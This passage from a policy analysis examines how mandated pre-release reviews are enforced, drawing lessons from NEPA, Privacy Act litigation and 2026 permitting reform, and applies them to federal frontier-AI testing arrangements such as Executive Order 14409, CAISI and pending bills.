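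Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. Knutson (2026) reports in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* that Jackson thought the harm to even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government. The stay came less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Federal law bars states from systematically purging their voter rolls in the last 90 days before an election, but the Justice Department has argued that states may still remove individuals whom the federal government flags.

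A stay reflects the court's prediction about the appeal, so the plaintiffs could still win. But even with strong facts, injured members and damaging internal documents, they stopped the system only briefly, and only after states had used it.

### What courts did with NEPA

NEPA doesn't contain a right to sue either, but courts began enforcing it almost at once. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for environmental review. The Commission's staff had to prepare an environmental statement to accompany the license application, but the hearing board did not have to consider it unless somebody raised an environmental issue. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the D.C. Circuit held that this made "a mockery of the Act". It ruled that the Commission had to weigh environmental effects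 at every important stage and that the courts would check that it did.

Standing is easier to show for a dam than for a database. Sooknanan repeated the Supreme Court's example of a person who lives next to a dam site and can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam. That neighbor can see the bulldozers, but someone whom an agent scans with Mobile Fortify may never learn where the photo went.

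The Supreme Court later limited what NEPA plaintiffs could win. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a ski resort proposed for national forest land in Washington State. State wildlife officials feared that the area would lose half its mule deer. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to analyze the worst case and to have a complete plan for reducing the harm. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and held that the Forest Service had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt any.

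An AI mandate would have a similar gap if a developer could promise safeguards in its review and drop them after release. The law should make each promised safeguard a condition of the sign-off.

In *Seven County*, the Utah railway case, a lower court had rejected the Board's approval because the Board had not fully studied the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to its reasonable choices about how far a study goes. It also held that a flawed study doesn't necessarily void the approval, at least without reason to believe that a better study might have led the agency to refuse the project. That is hard to show when an agency's leaders want the project.

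The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permits, counted 387 NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies were already winning about 80 percent of them. The threat of a suit may still have improved many studies that nobody challenged, and that effect wouldn't appear in a count of rulings.

Two early rulings after *Seven County* show that plaintiffs can prove a fault and still fail to stop a project, or lose before a court examines the fault. They are too few to show how the agencies' success rate has changed. In June 2025 a federal appeals court found that the Bureau of Land Management had not adequately explained part of its decision on Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. The court sent the decision back for a better explanation but left the approval in force.

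The other case concerned an immigration detention center that Florida built in the Everglades without any NEPA review. In August 2025 a trial judge ordered officials to wind it down, but an appeals court suspended the order two weeks later. The appeals judges reasoned that the center was probably not a federal project, because the state had paid for it and the federal government had not yet reimbursed the state.

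Judges can check whether a study exists more confidently than they can judge whether it is good, so drafters can turn questions of quality into questions of fact. A judge asked whether the developer adequately considered biological risks is likely to defer. But a judge needs little technical knowledge to decide whether the developer ran the listed tests on the released version, before release, and had an independent reviewer sign the results.

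### Comparing the means of enforcement

Lawsuits are only one way to enforce a review, and each alternative depends on a different person being willing to act.

| Means | Who has to act | Main cost | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private right to sue | An injured person, or a group with injured members | Legal fees on both sides, and delay | Nobody can show an injury until the harm has happened |
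| Bar on spending | Congress, usually every year | A fight over the budget | The bar lapses, or the agency uses other money |
| Automatic stop on deployment | Whoever controls access or payment | Harmless systems wait too | Officials call the launch something else |
| Fines | The reviewing office, and often a court | Investigators and lawyers | The fine is smaller than the profit from launching early |
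| Inspector general | An official inside the government | Permanent staff with access to secrets | The agency rejects the recommendation |

Congress used a **bar on spending** to enforce a review of CAPPS II, a planned DHS system for rating airline passengers by risk. A 2003 law barred DHS from spending money to deploy it, except for tests, until GAO had reported on whether it met eight conditions, including accuracy and privacy protection. In February 2004, GAO reported that DHS had not fully met seven of them. DHS dropped the system that year, and Congress put similar conditions on its successor, Secure Flight, which did not start checking passengers until 2009.

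That is a better result than any of the PIA suits achieved, but it took sustained attention from Congress. President Bush also declared that he would treat GAO's role in approving Secure Flight as advisory, because Congress cannot let its own agent block the executive branch. The exception for tests also created a gap, and GAO found in 2005 that DHS had not fully told the public how it was using personal data to test Secure Flight.

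Many spending bars apply only to money "made available by this Act". A bar on SAVE would also have to cover application fees, because USCIS, which runs SAVE, gets most of its money from them. A spending bar can't stop a company that uses its own money, though it can stop agencies from buying the company's product.

Nothing automatically stopped SAVE from launching when the agencies ignored the Privacy Act's 30-day rule. An automatic stop works better if the launch needs something from a person outside the project. Before SAVE could search Social Security records, for example, somebody at SSA had to open the connection. If the law had forbidden that person to open it without the number of a published notice, the missing notice would have come up before the launch. The president's order would still have put pressure on SSA, but a clear legal prohibition would have given the employee a better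 reason to refuse.

The law could bar agencies from paying for an AI system or connecting it to their networks until the system has an entry in the public register. It could also require cloud companies to check for an entry before offering a commercial model to customers. That check would miss developers that run their own data centers or publish a model's weights for anyone to download, so enforcing the review against them would require fines or a court order.

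The law also has to define when deployment begins. The judge in the census case chose the day the questionnaires went into the mail. An AI developer could argue that a "preview" for a million users isn't a release. A better starting point would be the first use of the model by anyone outside the team that builds and tests it.

To deter a company from skipping the review, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed what the company gains by skipping. Suppose that launching a month early is worth $50 million, and that a violator has a 40 percent chance of being fined. A $10 million fine would cost the company $4 million on average, so skipping the review would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $125 million ($50 million divided by 0.4) to remove the gain. A fine for each day of unreviewed use is better than a fixed sum because it also gives the company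 a reason to stop.

Fines hardly work on agencies, which pay with public money. Congress could allow fines against the responsible officials personally, as the Privacy Act already does. An official who willfully keeps a system of records without the required notice commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and in the SAVE case it was defending the system in court. Personal fines therefore offer little protection when the president has ordered the violation, because the executive branch would have to prosecute its own officials.

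**Inspectors general.** An inspector general can examine classified systems that no plaintiff knows about, and doesn't need standing. But the office can only make recommendations. In 2023 the DHS inspector general recommended that ICE stop using purchased phone-location data until it had an approved PIA, and ICE refused. A mandate could give such findings more force by requiring the agency to stop using the system within 30 days unless its head publicly rejects the finding and gives reasons. The head could still reject every finding in this way.

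### Writing a right to sue

A private right to sue is still useful as a backup, because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of anyone in government. EPIC lost its case because Section 208's statement of purpose was narrow, so an AI mandate should state that one of its purposes is to let the public examine the risks of AI systems before release. It should also give everyone a right to request a copy of the review, and to sue if the developer or office refuses. The plaintiff could then base the suit on the refused request, as in a case under the Freedom of Information Act.

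Congress can't solve the whole problem this way, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury whatever a statute says. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided a case against a credit bureau that had wrongly labeled thousands of people as potential terrorists or criminals. The Court let about 1,800 of them sue over the errors because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses, but not the roughly 6,000 others whose false reports had stayed in its files.

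This limit matters most for the worst AI risks. A job applicant rejected by an unreviewed hiring tool has an injury much like the Texas voters'. But if a company releases a model that could help someone make a virus, everyone is slightly less safe, and nobody can show a particular injury until an attack happens. A right to information might get the review published, but a court would probably not let an ordinary citizen block the release. For those risks, the reviewing office needs its own power to go to court, and state attorneys general need the same power so they can act if the federal office won't.

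State legislatures have more freedom, because the constitutional rule on standing applies only to federal courts. A state mandate could let any resident sue in state court over a missing review, if the state's own constitution allows it.

The mandate should also say who can be sued. The APA covers only federal agencies, so a right to sue a developer has to be in the mandate itself. Otherwise, plaintiffs could sue the reviewing office for failing to act but not the company that skipped the review. The mandate should also say that its remedies don't replace those in other laws. In the SAVE case, the government argued that the Privacy Act's own limited remedies ruled out a suit under the APA, and the plaintiffs had to spend part of the case defeating that argument.

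After *Seven County*, a drafter should not leave the remedy to the judge's discretion. The mandate could require a court to suspend any system that went into use without a finished review, unless the defendant proves suspension would endanger people. The plaintiff would not have to show that a review would have changed the decision. A late review should not legalize the earlier use, and the system should stay off until the review has been public for as long as the law required. For minor errors in a finished review, a correction within 30 days is enough. If a court could only shut the system down, it might choose to ignore the error.

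Finally, the drafter should search existing law for clauses like the 1996 one that rescued SAVE. A new mandate can state that it applies despite these older clauses and list the important ones by number. It can also state that a later law overrides it only by naming it. A future Congress could ignore that instruction, but it would give judges a reason not to read an exception into a later law that never mentions the review.

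## Keeping the review affordable

A well-enforced mandate can still fail if legislators decide that it costs too much. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which tightens deadlines for NEPA reviews and restricts lawsuits over them. It passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) shows that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate version. One of the Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse, is among the Senate's most persistent campaigners on climate change.

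### Why reviews lose their supporters

Critics of NEPA are most persuasive when a review delays something that environmentalists want. ACORE, a trade group for renewable energy, told a Senate committee that, as of June 2024, large projects in a federal permit-coordination program needed about four years for an impact statement. About a third had taken more than four and a half years, and half of those were transmission lines. An impact statement must compare a new line with doing nothing, but nobody has to count the pollution from old power plants that keep running while the agency writes the statement.

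The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a similar argument from the right. It says it wants to keep substantive environmental protections but make review "proportionate to real-world risk", and it objects to procedures that add cost but do little to reduce risk.

The costs of a review are easier to see than its benefits. A developer knows what a two-year delay cost and can tell a senator. If a study leads an official to move a pipeline away from a river, nobody hears about the spill this prevented. A review can therefore lose support even when it is worth the money.

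### How long the statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found that environmental impact statements finished from 2010 to 2017 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.6 years, and that a quarter took less than 2.2 years. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) added another year of statements and found the same average and a median of 3.5 years.

The latest count, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), covers 1,903 statements. It measures the time to the final statement rather than to the agency's decision, so its figures are a few months shorter.

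| Year finished | Finished within two years | Median time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement came before Congress set deadlines in June 2023, so the deadlines can't explain it. The table also leaves out statements that agencies haven't finished, including some of the slowest cases.

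On the older measure, which runs to the decision, the median fell from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 in 2021–2024, and the average fell from 4.5 to 3.8. The average is higher because a few statements take extremely long, including fifteen that took between 13 and 14 years. The Council reasonably prefers the median as a measure of the typical case, but a company deciding whether to start a project also has to worry that its review will be one of the slow ones.

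Length is harder to track. In its 1978 rules, the Council said that a statement should normally be less than 150 pages. It later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 had an average of 661 pages and a median of 447. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center that favors lighter regulation, gives an average of more than 1,000 pages and says that statements have grown over time. The two averages come from different data, so the difference between them isn't enough to show growth.

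### What causes the delay

The Council did not try to measure causes or subtract the months when work had stopped. A statement that took six years may have sat untouched for three of them while the applicant looked for money. But it did find a median wait of 2.8 months between the final statement and the decision, though its rules required a wait of only 30 days. It took this as a sign that something other than those rules was delaying decisions.

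The best evidence on what causes delays comes from a 2022 study of more than 41,000 Forest Service NEPA decisions by the legal scholars John Ruple and Jamie Pleune and the statistician Erik Heiny. They concluded that delays often came from small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws. The Forest Service may not be typical, but none of these causes would go away if Congress shortened the environmental study.

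Lawsuits are rarer than the debate suggests. The Breakthrough Institute counted 387 appeals court cases, or about 39 a year, while agencies finished about 127 impact statements and tens of thousands of smaller reviews each year. The appeals court cases were slow, and the institute found that they ended an average of 4.2 years after the contested review.

The fear of lawsuits probably costs more than the lawsuits themselves. ACORE says that agencies lengthen their reviews to "litigation-proof" them. Nobody has measured how many pages this adds, but officials have a clear incentive to do it, because they can't predict which omission a judge will object to and adding a chapter takes them little effort. BAAJA as introduced let a project's sponsor ask for a full impact statement in place of the shorter assessment, which suggests that companies think the same way. A sponsor would be unlikely to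 ask for more work unless it expected the longer study to hold up better in court.

### What NEPA's defenders answer

The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, points out that up to 98 percent of decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. Its review of the research found that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) adds that many projects never undergo NEPA review because they are on private land, use private money and need only state permits.

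Both replies are right about the typical project but weaker on the projects that matter most to Congress, because a long transmission line is much more likely to need a full statement than a new roof on a ranger station is. A law can lose support because of how it treats 2 percent of cases, even if its requirements are light for the other 98 percent.

The defenders' better argument is that if understaffing causes much of the delay, hiring more reviewers would speed up the work without making it worse, while a tighter deadline would mostly produce less thorough studies.

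### Page limits, deadlines and a fast track for sale

In 2023 Congress put the old 150-page guideline into the statute, along with the one-year and two-year deadlines. The page limits exclude appendices, so an agency can comply by moving material into them. The two-year deadline, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Major Changes to Federal Permitting and the National Environmental Policy Act*, runs from the earliest of several events, including the agency's finding that it needs to write a statement and its notice that the application is complete. An agency short of time can put off both the finding and the notice.

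An agency can also extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. If it misses the deadline, the sponsor can go to court and the judge sets a new one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* explains. A missed deadline does not automatically get the project approved.

Congress added a paid fast track in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. A sponsor who pays 125 percent of what the agency expects to spend on the study gets a one-year deadline for an impact statement, or 180 days for an assessment. Sponsors who write their own study pay 125 percent of the cost of supervising it.

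Charging sponsors a fee for a faster review makes sense if the fee pays for more reviewers, but Congress did not provide for the reviewing agency to keep the money. Without new staff, an agency can meet the faster deadline only by taking people off other projects, so sponsors who didn't pay wait longer.

### The 2026 permitting law

The House passed its own permitting bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196 on December 18, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). BAAJA became law instead a year later, and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the federal process in decades. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their NEPA procedures again, less than two years after most last did so.

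The law limits lawsuits in three ways. Opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of six years. Only people who commented on the project during its comment period can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can't cancel the approval. Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW) say the commenting requirement doesn't apply to projects whose comment period came before the law.

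BAAJA also sets a deadline for nearly every stage of a review and penalizes officials who miss it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a missed deadline can lead to a reallocation of staff time. If the delay goes on long enough, the head of a major permitting agency cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. Natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks excuse a delay if the agency can prove them by clear and convincing evidence, but a staff shortage does not.

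That last rule is the law's worst feature if the goal is to keep reviews from being hollowed out, because nothing comparable happens to an official who finishes a bad review on time. Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Permitting Bill Hands Agencies a Stopwatch, Not Staff* (2026) notes that the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Forest Service have lost large shares of their staff. The head of an understaffed agency can't hire without money from Congress, but can always approve a thinner study.

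Supporters and critics disagree about what the law will do. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) argues that NEPA reviews had become burdensome and too easy to attack in court. It also warns against officials using permits as a political weapon, and it supports the law's firm deadlines and limits on that power. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) welcomes the help for clean energy and the grid but warns that the law makes many permits irreversible, even when a later administration concludes that an earlier one granted them illegally. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) argues that without real remedies in court, the statute will be virtually impossible to enforce against officials who act in bad faith.

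Sankar has the stronger argument on remedies. Sending a review back to the agency without stopping the project makes sense when a finished study contains a single mistake. But if the same rule applies to a project whose study was never serious, the builders can finish the road while the agency rewrites the study.

An AI mandate should copy the short filing period but not the other two limits. Developers deserve to know within months whether someone will challenge a release, but the period should start only when the review is published. A rule that only commenters may sue would prevent anyone from suing over systems like Mobile Fortify, because nobody can comment on a review that the agency keeps secret.

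### Would an AI mandate become another NEPA?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has used NEPA as a warning against mandatory audits and impact assessments for AI. Thierer argues that such studies start small and then grow, because interest groups ask for new topics and lawyers advise adding pages. He expects this to slow innovation and create heavy paperwork.

This objection is more serious for AI than for railways, because a review that took the 2024 median of 26 months would last longer than most frontier models stay competitive. The cost would also fall more heavily on small projects. A $1 million review adds 0.1 percent to a $1 billion development project but 20 percent to a $5 million one, so large companies might welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford.

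The best way to keep the review affordable is to make the duty narrower than NEPA's. NEPA covers any significant effect on the human environment, so an opponent can always name another effect that the agency should have studied. An AI mandate can instead list the dangers to test for and specify how to report the results. A developer that has run those tests has little reason to write 400 pages in its own defense. *Seven County* also made it harder for NEPA plaintiffs to demand a wider study, but Congress would do better to set the scope of an AI review itself than leave it to the courts.

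A closed list of tests may miss the next serious risk. The reviewing office should be able to add a test by regulation, with an estimate of the hours it will take, and to add one immediately if there is evidence of serious danger. Legislators will also want the review to cover copyright, jobs and electricity use. These are real issues, but other laws can deal with them, and a safety review that has to cover them all will be slow.

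Reusing earlier work saves more time than limiting page counts. If a developer changes one capability of a model that has already been reviewed, it should repeat the tests that the change could affect and carry over the other results. BAAJA as introduced let agencies accept some state and tribal reviews in place of their own. An AI office could likewise accept tests from a foreign institute that used the same methods on the same version of the model. Large developers already test their models before release, so much of the added cost would come from the outside check.

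None of this fully answers Thierer, because Congress could pass a narrow mandate and widen it later. The office should publish the median review time every year, and the time for the slowest tenth of cases, so that supporters would see delays before losing a vote over them.

### What silence should mean

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the office misses it. The rule can let the developer launch or make it wait for approval. The Food and Drug Administration uses both rules. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

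Suppose an AI office has ten reviewers, each of whom finishes one case a month, and ten new cases arrive every month. The deadline is two months. The office keeps up until the administration cuts the staff to five and leaves them to take the cases in order. A year later, the two rules have produced very different results:

| After one year | Full staff | Half staff, silence means approval | Half staff, silence means wait |
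|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Launched without review | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Still in the queue | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Queue facing a new case | None | 2 months | 12 months |

When products are approved automatically unless the office responds, a hostile administration can hollow out the review just by cutting staff. Developers have no reason to complain, because their products still launch within two months, and the office can still report that it met every deadline.

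If companies must wait for a decision before deploying, no system escapes review, but the queue grows by five cases every month. After two years, a new case would wait two years for review, and Congress would be under heavy pressure to repeal the mandate. Officials could also block a company they dislike by doing nothing, a kind of abuse the Institute for Progress worries about in energy permits.

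The mandate should therefore use different rules for different risks. Suppose three of the ten monthly cases involve highly capable models and seven are minor. If the office didn't respond in time, the three would have to wait, while the seven would be approved automatically. The office would also have to review the three first. With five reviewers, it could review all three and two of the minor cases. The other five would launch after two months, and an auditor could test a sample of them later. Officials might label a dangerous model minor so that it gets approved, so the label should depend on the published triggers rather than on their judgment.

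If the administration cut the office to two reviewers, even the dangerous cases would pile up at a rate of one a month. Those cases should then go to the second reviewer after 60 days, as the office's staffing rule provides. The developer should also have the right to ask a court to set a date for the decision, as project sponsors do under NEPA, but the court should not be able to approve the launch.

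Deadlines should start when the developer submits a complete file, so that a developer can't send half the results and wait for time to run out. The office should have ten days to name anything missing. Otherwise it could keep delaying the start of the review period. If the developer changes the model during the review, the office should get extra time for the tests that the change affects.

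## Testing the current AI arrangements and bills against the record

No federal statute requires frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to be tested before release. Since 2023, federal testing has depended on two executive orders, a handful of agreements with developers and a framework that the White House keeps secret. Several bills would require testing, but they repeat some of the mistakes made with environmental and privacy reviews.

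### From a reporting duty to a set of agreements

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty for AI developers in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the results of its safety tests, but it could release the model without waiting for a reply. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months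 after it was issued.

The office that tested models survived under another name. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without a statute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described Secretary Lutnick's plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main point of contact.

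CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026, then switched to Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process. Fall resigned in July. MeriTalk also counts Burns as a director and cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign.

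NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. He had led NIST only since June 30 and is also an under secretary of commerce, according to the American standards organization ANSI (2026). The State Department's privacy reviews also depended on an official with other jobs, and that arrangement worked badly.

The agreements with developers have been steadier. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. Those agreements survived the change of president, though CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

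Voluntary testing therefore outlived the mandatory reports. The reports rested on an executive order, so their end reflects that legal footing more than a weakness of mandates in general. The Congressional Research Service points out gaps in the original two voluntary agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

### Thirty days' access under a secret framework

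President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

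The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and NIST's director is one of several officials they must consult. CAISI may still run tests, but the NSA now decides which models qualify under the order. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

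The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, since they don't take money from developers. But they do take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the NSA.

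The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. They met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on October 13.

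Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings, who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, developers must limit their employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Several officials conduct the review rather than a single office. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This is sensible because a test of an early version can miss later changes, as the Federal Aviation Administration found with Boeing's MCAS.

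In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the framework. A startup can't tell whether its next model is covered or how to prepare. Without a list of covered models and their review dates, outsiders also can't run the simplest test for hollowing out, which is to check whether a review finished before the model's release.

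### When the government stopped asking

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice it forced both models out of public access, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

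The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that testing is now "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that one president can decide in secret which companies may release their products. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", in remarks that PYMNTS quoted from Politico.

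OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it chose freely, because the government had just taken a rival's models off the market. These two cases show that the lack of a licensing law does little to protect a company, though they don't show that every release needs permission. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to require permits for AI models without statutory authority. The administration didn't need to try, because export law already gave it a way to restrict a model. That law also exempts most such decisions from suits under the Administrative Procedure Act.

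### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing is already happening, which is an advantage because a bill could take years to pass and its regulations would take longer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that CAISI tests models before release without any new law. It cites a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for labs to share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before launch, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels.

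Flexibility also helps because the science is unsettled. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Testers working under an agreement can drop a test as soon as they find it useless, while a regulator usually has to propose the change and take comments first. Companies may also show more to testers who can't fine them.

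The institute mainly objects to a mandate because it believes a later administration will use any required approval as a political tool. The export controls in June make that fear more credible but weaken the objection, because officials restricted Anthropic's models without an approval law. The risk of abuse is a reason to limit officials' power over releases, whether testing is voluntary or mandatory.

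The disagreement is about whether developers will still cooperate when a test threatens a valuable launch. Five companies have signed agreements, but a company could decline to submit its next model without breaking federal law. It would be most tempted to decline when a competitor was about to release first. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part.

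The voluntary agreements could continue alongside a mandate. CAISI could keep developing new tests with companies that volunteer, while the law required only tests that had proved reliable. The voluntary work would supply the evidence for later rules, and the companies least willing to cooperate would still have to run the required tests.

### Four arrangements, four reviewers

Three proposals would go further than Order 14409. The most detailed is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with text dated July 22. Obernolte had released an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

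Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy.

The third proposal is a blueprint for a federal law rather than a bill. OpenAI published it as "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" on the day Trump signed Order 14409. Khan reviewed it provision by provision in a piece with the same title.

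| Question | Order 14409 and its framework | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Executive order and unpublished framework | Statute, with regulations due in 180 days | Statute that ends after seven years unless renewed | Proposal for a statute |
| Trigger | Classified test of cyber ability | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties based on revenue and spending | More than 10^26 operations | "Severe risk", not defined |
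| Exceptions | Open models; any developer that declines | Access given for development or evaluation; delayed reports for confidential releases | Use that stays within the developer's custody | Harms outside the severe-risk list, such as fraud |
| Sign-off | No single office | A private verifier gives an opinion, but nobody approves a release | Developer must take part but doesn't have to pass | CAISI evaluates but can't block |
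| Reviewer's independence | NSA sets the standard and applies it | Commerce licenses the verifier, and the developer hires it | Department under the president's control | CAISI develops its methods with the companies |
| Publication | None required | Redacted reports within 30 days | No duty to publish test results | Companies' own reports, with redactions |
| Enforcement | None in the order | Up to $1 million a day; emergency suspensions | Ban on release without taking part; at least $1 million a day | Audits, liability and purchasing rules, with details left open |
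| Deadline | Up to 30 days' access | A report every six months, not tied to releases | None for finishing a test | Developer may launch if CAISI is late |

Each column has a different main reviewer: the NSA, private verifiers, the Department of Energy and CAISI. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role and puts a new under secretary of commerce in charge. If it became law, CAISI's staff, who have the most experience testing these models for the government, might have to move or start again. A bill that creates a new reviewer should specify what happens to the old reviewer's staff, methods and agreements.

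### Which developers the duty reaches

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on a new model no later than its release. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer must hire an independent verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. To count as very large, it must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years.

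A developer needs a verifier only if it meets both the research spending and revenue thresholds. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford, but a poor one of how capable its model is. A company that spent $12 billion on research but earned only $3 billion would not need a verifier, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

The under secretary can raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. The bill also requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers dangerous models and leaves out harmless ones, taking better training methods into account. But keeping up with better methods requires lowering the compute threshold, which the bill doesn't allow. The bill should let the threshold move in both directions, or let the under secretary call in a particular model below it for review.

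The bill handles some evasions better. It counts the computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It also covers risks from a very large developer's internal use of its models, which a review limited to public releases would miss.

Its definition of "deploy" is less careful. It excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a developer could describe a preview for thousands of customers as an evaluation. A developer can also delay publishing its report for as long as a release stays confidential for security reasons, though it must send the report to the under secretary by the time of that release.

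### Whether anyone can stop a release

None of the three proposals would require a model to pass a test before release.

The Risk Evaluation Act would require covered models to be studied, but it would not make their release depend on the results. A developer could not release a covered model unless it was taking part in the Energy Department's program, which is an unusually strong penalty for skipping a study. Taking part is the only condition, so a company could still release a model that the department found could help someone build a weapon. The department would have 360 days from the law's passage to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

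OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, so staff cuts alone would weaken it.

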